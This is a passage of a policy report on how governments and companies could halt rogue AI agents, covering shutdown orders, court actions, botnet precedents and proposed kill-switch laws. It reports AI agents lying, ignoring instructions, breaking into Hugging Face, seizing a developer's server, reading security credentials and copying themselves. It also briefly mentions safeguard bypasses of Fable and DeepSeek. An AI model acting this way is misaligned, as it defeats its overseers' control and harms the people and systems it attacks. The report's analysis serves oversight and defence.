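The people affected by a rogue agent often notice it first. Hugging Face detected the break-in six days before OpenAI's alert, and the hobbyists at DN42 were worried about an agent's plans within two hours, a day before its operator saw the bill. But the people affected can protect only their own systems. The agent can continue elsewhere unless they know which company to call and that company takes the call seriously.

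Anthropic's incidents also took place in tests. Besides the software package that Claude Mythos 5 published, the Institute for Security and Technology describes a Claude agent that used social engineering, meaning deception aimed at people, during a hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had permitted. When a test is permitted, responders at least know whose agent it is and whom to call. The think tank rates three of the summer's incidents at level 2 on its scale from 0 to 5, well below the turning point at level 4. They include the year's best-known case, the one at Hugging Face.

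### Three hundred incidents a month

Most reported cases are much smaller. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from Britain's AI Security Institute, counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) says the count covers AI systems that escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. The count can therefore include an agent that only lied about whether it had finished a task.

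The Observatory finds its cases on X, where people post screenshots and transcripts of their sessions with AI systems. Researchers using this method collected 183,420 transcripts and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one for every 263 transcripts. According to Eastern Eye (2026), the Observatory has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, most of them posted by software developers using AI in their work. A developer whose coding agent ignores an instruction can usually close the program without help from a cloud provider or government.

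If every incident in the July count had triggered an emergency review, officials would have had to handle about ten a day. The increase since June may mean that agents are misbehaving more, but more people are also using them, and OpenAI's announcement on July 21 probably encouraged users to post about their own agents.

The Observatory says it probably undercounts incidents, because it includes only those that someone noticed, recognised as important and posted about publicly. This is a serious gap for governments, since employees of AI companies rarely post their security alerts on X. The count can show that agents often disobey their users, but officials could not have learned from it about the agents at OpenAI. The public learned of the June 27 alert in August, when OpenAI published its report.

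## How governments order a shutdown and how long it takes

The US government forced two of Anthropic's newest models offline in one evening, a month before the incident at Hugging Face, in which no government order stopped the agents. Congress has not passed a law for stopping AI, so the government used an export-control law. Officials have several general powers like this one, and the powers that require the fewest people to agree are the quickest to use.

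| Route | Who decides | What officials must show | Whom it binds | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal call | Any senior official | Nothing | Nobody | A 90-minute demand, which Anthropic did not meet |
| Administrative directive | The head of an agency or department | Whatever the statute requires, often without a hearing first | The companies it names or the industry it covers | Under five hours from letter to shutdown (Anthropic); three days from crash to grounding (Boeing 737 MAX) |
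| Court order or warrant | A judge | Probable cause for a warrant, likely irreparable harm for an injunction | The people or machines the order describes | Three to six weeks from public warning to action (the Cyclops Blink botnet and infected Microsoft Exchange servers) |
| Sanctions and emergency economic powers | The president and the Treasury | Usually a foreign threat | People and companies under US jurisdiction | 34 months from public report to sanctions (Triton malware) |

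The times start from different events, so they support only a rough ranking.

### A telephone call

An official can phone a company and ask it to switch something off. The official doesn't need a statute or a judge's approval to ask, but the company is free to refuse.

Such requests often work. In the spring of 2026, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills. Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source close to the company quoted in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI later delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It did so under protest, Perez reports, although the government's only leverage was a set of voluntary testing agreements.

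Companies have reasons to agree to a government's request even when the law doesn't require it, because the same government awards contracts and can take harsher measures. On June 12, Anthropic refused such a request and received a binding order within hours.

### The order of June 12

The two models, which Anthropic had released on June 9, were versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive work.

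Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy had first mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. A source quoted in Cai and Haslett's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (2026) says Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

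On Friday morning Bessent met the White House chief of staff, the National Cyber Director and other senior officials to decide what to do. The White House had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings, and afterward officials believed they had proof.

Accounts of the next few hours differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for the chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon and were speaking to him within 75 minutes. Amodei argued in three calls that the bypass was narrow and that a general one would be far more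 dangerous, but he did not persuade the officials.

The binding order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department uses this kind of letter, called an "is informed" letter, to tell a specific company that it needs a licence for a specific export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic now had to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, or face civil and criminal penalties.

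The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules can treat sharing a technology with a foreigner in the country as an export. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m.

The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. The government therefore had to satisfy itself that the danger was real, but it didn't have to convince the company or a judge before the order took effect.

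### The disputed deadline and warning

Reports disagree about when the 90 minutes began. Axios places the deadline before the letter, as do Herrera and Nolan. If the period began with the 1 p.m. call, it expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before Anthropic received anything in writing. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the directive itself. That would have given it until 6:51 p.m., about three hours before the models went offline.

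The first version is more convincing because it comes from reporters who interviewed people on both sides within a week, while the law firm wrote a month later. In both versions, Anthropic took longer than 90 minutes.

The two sides also dispute whether Anthropic had any earlier warning. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never before indicated that it saw the export of Fable as a security threat. Anthropic's side also says the company told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. In the White House's version, reported in Axios' *They screwed us*, the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replies that the company revoked that access without any such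 threat.

Both sides could be partly right, because a threat over who was using Mythos would not have warned Anthropic about a flaw in Fable's safeguards. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, also reports that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. Officials had probably chosen their legal tool before Jassy called, so the one day between his call and the shutdown may understate how long the government would take in a case it had not anticipated.

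### Eighteen days to switch back on

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, and talks opened at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier in the meantime. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary industry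 standard.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises a narrower problem. Export rules apply when somebody "releases" a technology, and the Commerce Department has said that merely being able to access a technology is not a release.

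None of this slowed the shutdown, because Anthropic obeyed before arguing. A lawsuit might not have brought the models back any sooner. When Anthropic sued over a Pentagon ban in March 2026, it waited 17 days for its first injunction, according to the dates in eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026).

### How far the June order is a precedent

The order shows that the US government can get an AI model switched off within hours under existing law if it knows which company to address and the company complies. Both conditions held in June. Amazon's report named the product, so attribution took no time. The decision took most of the day. Anthropic's engineers shut the model down four hours and 39 minutes after the letter, as officials had no way to switch it off themselves.

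The target was also a product on sale, and the government was worried about what people might do with it. The same law would fit a rogue agent poorly, because an export licence governs who may have access to a technology, while the danger from a rogue agent is what it does. If Lutnick had sent OpenAI an identical letter in July about the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to keep its foreign employees away from the models, but it would not have had to end the test. Anthropic shut off Fable and Mythos for everyone only because it couldn't separate the users covered by the letter from the rest.

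### Other agencies, and Europe

Aviation regulators have much clearer powers to ground aircraft. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, the second to crash in five months. China grounded the model on March 11 and the European regulator on March 12. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on March 13 with an emergency order that took effect immediately, though it let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. All three regulators acted before anyone had established the cause. Perez points out that the FAA later lifted the ban under a defined procedure, which required specified repairs to every aircraft before it flew again.

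Three days is slow compared with the June order, but the FAA was grounding a whole class of aircraft at many airlines. It could do this because it already knew who operated every aircraft and had engineers who understood them. No regulator has a comparable list of AI agents.

Other US agencies have weaker powers. If a workplace-safety inspector finds workers in imminent danger, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to close the plant. The environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order over air pollution when a lawsuit would take too long, but the order lasts at most 60 days.

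The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For other AI systems that break the rules, national authorities give the company no more than 15 working days to fix or withdraw the system, and step in themselves if the company misses the deadline. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, which the people overseeing the system at the company that uses it have the right to press, but public authorities do not.

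Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatened serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. The Act is meant for disasters, and one agent stealing one firm's files would not come close to justifying its use.

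### Court orders against botnets

Judges have more experience than any AI regulator with stopping harmful software that runs on many machines. Three US operations against hijacked computers show how they do it.

In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut allowed the Justice Department to replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. The substitute servers responded to infected computers with a command to stop running the malware. By then, Coreflood had been active for most of a decade and had infected about two million computers.

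The second operation concerned Microsoft Exchange, software that runs companies' email. Microsoft disclosed on March 2, 2021, that hackers were breaking into Exchange servers and leaving behind small programs that let them return. Many owners removed these programs, but hundreds of servers still had them weeks later. On April 13, 42 days after Microsoft's disclosure, the Justice Department announced that a court had authorised the FBI to delete the programs remotely without asking the owners first.

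In the third case, British and US agencies warned the public on February 23, 2022, about Cyclops Blink, a botnet that Russian military intelligence ran on infected firewalls and routers. Most of the devices were still infected in mid-March. A court first authorised the FBI to act on March 18, 23 days after the warning, and the Justice Department announced on April 6 that it had removed the malware from the devices that controlled the rest of the botnet.

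These delays include time before officials went to court, so they don't show that judges need weeks to sign an order. In the two later cases, officials first gave owners time to clean up their own machines, then went to court over those that remained. Investigators also had to learn how the malware received its commands before they could use that channel against it. The full delay may have been longer, because the count starts from a public warning and the government may have known of the problem earlier. More generally, Perez points out that a fast judge cannot shorten the time it takes to detect a threat, work out how to disrupt it and prepare the application.

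This route is useful against a rogue agent because the government needn't know who is responsible. The defendants in the Coreflood case were "John Doe 1-13". Companies can also sue unidentified defendants, as Microsoft did in 2010 when it sued 27 John Does over the Waledac botnet. English courts grant injunctions against unidentified people too. In *AMP v. Persons Unknown*, the High Court barred whoever had a woman's stolen intimate photographs from distributing them. Such an order has no effect on the agent itself, and an unknown operator may ignore it, so it helps most when a company that controls a server or a web address will carry it out.

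A court can compel people who refuse a request made by telephone, but the bookkeeping firm's files would be gone before a prosecutor had finished drafting the application for an order. The botnet cases are a better model for the later stage of an incident, when responders have stopped the main damage and are looking for what is left.

### Sanctions

Sanctions are the slowest route. In 2017 investigators found Triton, malware built to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, after it accidentally shut the plant down. The security company FireEye described it publicly on December 14, 2017. On October 23, 2020, more than 34 months later, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute connected with the malware.

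A president who wants to use emergency economic powers must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Signing the order could take minutes, but working out whom to sanction takes much longer, as it did with Triton. Sanctions forbid people and companies under US jurisdiction to deal with the target. This could put pressure on a foreign hosting company that keeps a dangerous agent running, but it wouldn't directly shut the agent down. Sanctions would have been irrelevant to OpenAI's agents, which came from an American company's own test.

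### Who may order an AI system to stop

Perez searched 40 AI laws, standards and company policies for stopping powers and found binding ones in only seven. Most of the seven apply to a service or to a product's place on the market. Three provide for stopping an AI system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law.

The European version leaves that stop to companies. South Korea's older digital-services law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, since dozens of officials could make the demand and the law prepares none of them for it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the most complete. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix,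 suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

No American AI law gives anyone the power to order a shutdown. An executive order from early June 2026 assigns AI security tasks to five senior officials, including the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director, but it does not specify who may halt a system or which of the five is in charge. Those two officials were on the phone with Amodei on June 12, but the shutdown order came from the Commerce Secretary, who is not one of the five.

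AI lawmakers have concentrated on the companies that build and offer models. None of the 40 documents in the survey covers the rented servers on which an agent's harness runs, the processors in those servers or their electricity supply. An official who wanted the bookkeeping firm's cloud provider to isolate a server would find no basis for it in any of the documents, and would have to persuade the provider or go to court.

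### When officials would find out

All these routes begin when an official hears of the case. New reporting laws are supposed to ensure that officials are told, but their deadlines are long compared with a scenario that unfolds in hours.

| Place | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or for the urgent cases an authority such as the police | In force |
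| New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or for the urgent cases an authority such as the police | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| European Union | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office or a national authority | In force for the most capable general-purpose models |
| United Kingdom | No deadline specific to AI; 72 hours for many breaches of personal data | The data-protection regulator | In force |

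The European figures for general-purpose models come from a code of practice that companies sign voluntarily. The AI Act itself requires reports without undue delay.

The 24-hour deadline wouldn't apply in the bookkeeping example because nobody's life is at risk, and it would pass long after the last file had gone. If an agent started as one copy and the number of copies doubled every six hours, there would be 16 by the 24-hour deadline and 4,096 by New York's 72-hour deadline. California's ordinary deadline is 15 days, five times as long as New York's.

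These times are also maximums, counted from when the company discovers the incident. A responsible company might report immediately, but the time it takes to notice its own rogue agents doesn't count toward the deadline.

The laws also leave companies to judge whether an incident counts. California's and New York's laws both cover a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. By that standard, the June 27 alert, which OpenAI's staff judged harmless, would hardly have counted.

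OpenAI's staff found on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal server. If they had decided that day that the incident was reportable, California's ordinary deadline would have made the report due on July 20, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, the day the agents got back onto the internet. A two-day deadline would have fallen on July 7, just as OpenAI was restarting its tests. Only the two-day deadline would have given a regulator any chance to object before the agents got back online, and only if someone had read the report the same day.

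The duties in California and New York fall on developers of frontier models. A cloud company that isolates a suspicious server doesn't have to tell either state's AI office, and neither does a victim. Officials have learned of the year's main cases in other ways. Hugging Face went to the police about its break-in, and Amazon's warning about Fable reached the Treasury Secretary because Amazon's chief executive could call him directly, which a night engineer at a small hosting company could not do.

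A report can also reach an office that is unable to use it. Perez notes that neither state's law specifies what the recipient should do next or ensures that it has the technical knowledge and legal authority to intervene. California's emergency office would have to persuade a federal agency or a court to act, using evidence that came almost entirely from the developer.

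## Agents beyond one provider's reach

In each of the quick shutdowns of 2026, a company switched off something it controlled. An agent that runs partly or wholly somewhere else is harder to stop. In the table, "first provider" means the company whose service the agent is using when somebody notices it.

| Case | What the first provider can still do | Other companies that could act | What a government adds | Where the government fails too |
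|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies on several clouds | Stop its own copy and pass on the addresses of the others | The other clouds, or the API provider if the copies share a closed model | Simultaneous orders to every cloud in the country | Copies that nobody has found |
| Open-weight model on a small host | Switch off the machine | The data centre the host rents from, network carriers | An order if the host hesitates | The same weights at the next host |
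| Host that ignores complaints | Everything, but it won't | Carriers, domain registrars, payment firms | Seizure of servers and domains | Control systems with no registrar or known address |
| Host in another country | Everything, if it is willing | Carriers, registrars, payment firms | Requests to foreign police, sanctions | No authority over the host |
| Hardware the operator owns | Nothing, unless the agent also uses outside services | The internet provider, the electricity company | A search warrant | Machines at unknown addresses |
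| Stolen or resold account | Suspend it, along with the victim or the reseller's other customers | The bank, the reseller | A demand for the reseller's records | The agent's next account |
| Developer whose systems the agent controls | Cut the network or the power by hand | The developer's cloud provider | Orders to that provider, technical staff | Dependence on what the developer knows |
| Developer that refuses to stop | Everything, but it won't | Its cloud provider | A binding order with penalties | Data centres abroad |

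### Copies and accounts in several places

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent has put a copy of itself on each of three clouds. If each provider has an even chance of removing its copy within a day, and they decide independently, the chance that all three copies are gone after a day is one in eight. With ten clouds, the chance is below one in a thousand. Sharing evidence improves these odds, because a provider that receives a confirmed case with addresses and logs doesn't have to investigate from the beginning.

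The odds are much better if all the copies use one closed model, because its API provider can disable them together.

Suspending a stolen account also cuts off the victim. Resold accounts are a worse problem because the API provider sees one busy customer where there may be hundreds of users, and it can't tell which of them is the rogue agent without the reseller's records. It has to throttle everyone or wait. A government can demand those records, but a criminal reseller may not keep any. The bank can block the card that pays for the account, but a server rented a month in advance keeps running until the month ends. Meanwhile, an agent with a stock of accounts can move to the next one.

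### Why an API provider's switch can't reach copied weights

An API provider stops a model by refusing to answer requests. A copy of the weights running on someone else's machine sends the provider no requests, so revoking keys, banning the user or withdrawing the model has no effect on it. This applies to an open-weight model once it is released and to a closed model once its weights are stolen.

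*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these losses as permanent. Training a model to refuse harmful requests carries over to the copies, but people who hold the weights can often undo it. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

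The first responder is then whoever runs the server. A small host can switch off a machine as easily as Amazon can, if someone is on duty to do it. But the agent may already have installed the same weights elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. In July 2026, AISI found that the best of those it had tested, GLM-5.2, trailed the closed models by four to seven months on hacking. On short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated company networks it matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that on October 16, 2026, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. Across abilities in general, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between January and May.

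If open models keep trailing closed ones by about half a year, then by mid-2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best closed models of December 2026. But a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in skill. AISI saw some of its biggest jumps ever in two closed models released in April 2026, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

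An agent can be a problem even without the strongest model. Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 matched on the short tasks, produced a working copy in 81 per cent of Palisade's runs. The open models are also cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

No government can recall an open model once people around the world have downloaded it, so governments would have to act before its release. The White House's voluntary reviews cover only closed models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the same article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, defends open models by arguing that a defence built against one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang,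 which can change its tactics in a week. The July intrusion supports Delangue's case, since his company needed an open model to investigate it. But that is an argument for giving defenders good models, and a developer could also do that by granting them special access to a closed one.

### When the host ignores complaints

Some hosts won't or can't keep criminals out. Spamhaus (2026), which tracks the servers that control botnets, names providers that struggle to limit the number of botnet operators on their services. Other companies can act without such a host's cooperation. A network carrier can discard traffic to the host's addresses, a registrar can suspend a domain name, and a payment firm can stop handling the host's income, but none of these steps shuts down the machine itself.

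The carrier Lumen's attempts to block the botnet Kimwolf show how much this can achieve. Kimwolf consists mostly of unofficial Android TV boxes, the kind of device Anthropic tested self-spreading models on. In early October 2025, Lumen began discarding all traffic to the botnet's control servers. The operators restored service within hours, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. After one successful block, they moved a control domain to another address at the same hosting company in Utah, according to The Hacker News (2026).

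Over four months, Lumen blocked more than 550 servers belonging to Kimwolf and a related botnet. Kimwolf still grew from about 800,000 devices in mid-October to the more than 2 million reported in CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*. Lumen may well have slowed the growth, but the operators could quickly replace the rented servers it blocked, and the devices remained infected.

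The security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that Kimwolf's operators began controlling it through the I2P network in February 2026. I2P hides servers' addresses, so carriers can't use those addresses to block them.

Registrars have a similar problem, because they cannot remove server addresses that an attacker stores on a blockchain. In August 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, watched an attacker redirect a worm's entire control system with one transaction on the Ethereum blockchain, where the worm looked up its control servers. Other parts of the attack still relied on ordinary companies. Unit 42 found 453 public folders on the code-sharing site GitHub that matched the worm's method of sending out stolen data, and all of them were gone by the time it published its findings.

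### How companies contained Conficker

Companies can do more when they act together, and in 2009 they contained Conficker, one of the largest worms ever, without a government ordering them to. Conficker appeared on November 21, 2008, and spread to Windows computers whose owners hadn't installed a security update released four weeks earlier. Each infected computer calculated a list of 250 domain names a day and tried to contact them for instructions. The defenders had to block every name on the list because the worm's author needed to register only one to send instructions.

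*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes the early defence as almost a one-man effort. The company Support Intelligence was registering 500 of the names a day at its own expense. On January 28, 2009, it asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, for financial help. On February 3, researchers, the FBI and the companies that run .com and four other domain endings met in Atlanta, and those companies volunteered to block the names. Microsoft announced the coalition on February 12, 83 days after the worm appeared, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of the worm's author.

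Conficker's author then released a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, across at least 110 endings, many of them belonging to countries. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the coalition had less than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries. ICANN sent each country's registry a list of the names to block, but some registries refused to act without a court order.

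The blocking mostly worked. The botnet's author managed to update nearly a million computers but, in the coalition's view, never gained control of the botnet. This assessment comes from the Rendon Group's interviews with 15 coalition members, who had reason to judge their own work favorably. Millions of computers remained infected because the companies had no way to make owners clean them.

The delays were mostly organizational rather than technical. Somebody had to pay the registration fees, and ICANN had to consider exempting registries from parts of their contracts. News spread through personal contacts, so some participants knew less than others. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the Rendon Group's study, but the study found that the federal government had contributed little (Route Fifty, 2011). iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* adds that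 cooperation with internet providers and the police was also poor.

A similar coalition would have a harder time stopping a rogue agent. Computers infected with Conficker needed outside orders, so blocking those orders left them idle. An agent with its own copy of a model makes its own decisions and would keep running without them. Only an agent that depends on a closed model has an equivalent weakness, because its API provider can cut off access without the coordination across 100 countries that was needed against Conficker.

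### What only a state can compel

A state can force a company to act, which no coalition of volunteers can do. This matters even when the company isn't hostile. The registries that wanted a court order before blocking Conficker's domain names presumably feared breaking their own rules or the law, and an order would have resolved that concern. With a list of addresses, a government could also order every host in its country to isolate the listed machines within the same hour. Companies acting on their own would have to persuade the hosts one by one, and a host that had never heard of them might not reply.

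The case for state power is strongest when a developer refuses to stop its own agent. The developer holds the weights and may own the data centre, which rivals can't enter. A cloud company that rents servers to the developer could switch them off, but it would have to cut off one of its biggest customers on its own judgement. A government can impose penalties and, if those fail, send people to the data centre. In June, a binding order to Anthropic worked after a request had failed.

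No developer in the incidents of 2026 is known to have refused to stop a rogue agent. But a government would need this power most in a case that hasn't happened yet, so the lack of an example is a weak argument against it.

A developer might also want to stop an agent but be unable to. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read the credentials of the company's security tool. If they had used such credentials to disable the shutdown system, staff might have had to disconnect machines by hand. A cloud company hosting the machines could isolate them from outside, without relying on any account the agents had taken over. It would probably do so if the developer asked. A government order would help if the developer's managers couldn't be reached or couldn't agree, but officials would still need the developer's engineers to tell them which machines to isolate.

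### Across borders

A government order doesn't bind a foreign host that has no business in the country. The host's abuse team can still act, so emailing it good evidence may achieve more than a court order. Formal requests for legal help between countries often take months. The Kimwolf botnet had attacked targets around the world, yet the seizure that the U.S. Justice Department coordinated with Canada and Germany came more than five months after Lumen began blocking it.

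Borders limit the United States less than other countries, because the largest cloud companies are American and would have to obey its orders. Britain is in a weaker position. In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones, proposed letting ministers shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the idea in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, but said Britain also had to stop relying on foreign technology companies. Boost has a commercial interest in that argument, but he is right that closing a data centre in London would not stop an agent running in Virginia.

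### Outside the data centre

A government also needs to know where the agent is. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that shutting down a rogue AI confined to data centres is technically fairly simple, and that the hard part is finding it. In their optimistic scenario, it has reached a few data centres that responders can locate, for example from its internet addresses. In their pessimistic scenario, many copies run on home computers or a botnet, and tracing them may be "effectively impossible".

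Barnett and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also grade the technology for controlling AI hardware. They see no technical obstacle to monitoring or restricting chips in data centres, but say that no working prototypes exist for controls on consumer computers. They therefore want governments to start tracking AI chips before an emergency. They also suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and websites that offer online work, to keep an agent from spreading.

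The Kimwolf botnet is evidence that such agents would be hard to trace. It ran on 2 million TV boxes in people's homes, and most of the owners didn't know their boxes were infected. However, an agent that hides on such devices is less capable. Anthropic's team found that a model spread across TV boxes runs slowly. The strongest open models need server-grade processors, so an agent that uses one runs in a data centre or somewhere similar, where the operator may notice its power use on the electricity bill.

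This protection weakens as small models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Home computers may therefore be able to run something like today's best models by late 2027. Police with a warrant can seize one such computer if they know the address, but they can't search every house with a gaming PC.

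### RAND's last resorts

If a rogue AI had spread across the world and threatened humanity, a government might consider measures that don't require finding it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025, for RAND) examines three such measures, all of which the United States might be able to attempt alone and at short notice.

The most violent is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. One explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would therefore take

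15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

and even then the effect is uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field inside it to a tenth, and data centres may offer similar protection. The power grid would suffer badly, which would hurt people and might hurt the AI less. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but industry, finance and public safety depend on it. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

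- **Withdrawing routes.** The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. Nearly all of them would have to do so at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- **Disabling domain names.** Twelve organisations run the central servers of the domain name system, nine of them American. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. An AI could avoid the problem by using numerical addresses, which makes this measure harder on people than on the AI.
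- **Disconnecting cables and exchanges.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would remain. A full disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

Any of these would at best contain the AI. Responders would still have to remove it from every machine and organise that work without the internet. The companies best placed to help would also lose remote control of their own servers.

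Vermeer's third option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs, while "hunter/killer" programs would find and delete it. Nobody has built either for this purpose, and a self-spreading program designed to outcompete a rogue AI could itself get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and focus on preventing one. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, but thinks they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if responders can identify the targets.

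## Proposed emergency powers and duties on providers

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain spent much of 2026 debating emergency powers to shut down AI systems. Their proposals usually combine a standing duty on companies to build and maintain an off switch with a power that lets an official order a company to use it immediately.

A government's power to order an AI system restricted or shut down can exist separately from a company's duty to maintain an off switch. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models, although no federal law required the company to have an off switch. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended in August that organisations running agents keep the ability to "pull the plug" quickly. That recommendation is only advice and gives no official the right to order a shutdown.

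A tested shutdown switch speeds up execution no matter who makes the decision, whereas a power to order a shutdown speeds up the decision itself, and only when the owner refuses or cannot decide. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites a poll in which 86 per cent of American voters wanted companies to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. That is weak evidence that voters want a cabinet secretary to decide when to use it.

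### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that the agents at Hugging Face were its own. The bill contains both a duty on companies and an emergency power for the government. Companies would keep the controls, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use those controls. Officials would not get a switch of their own, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

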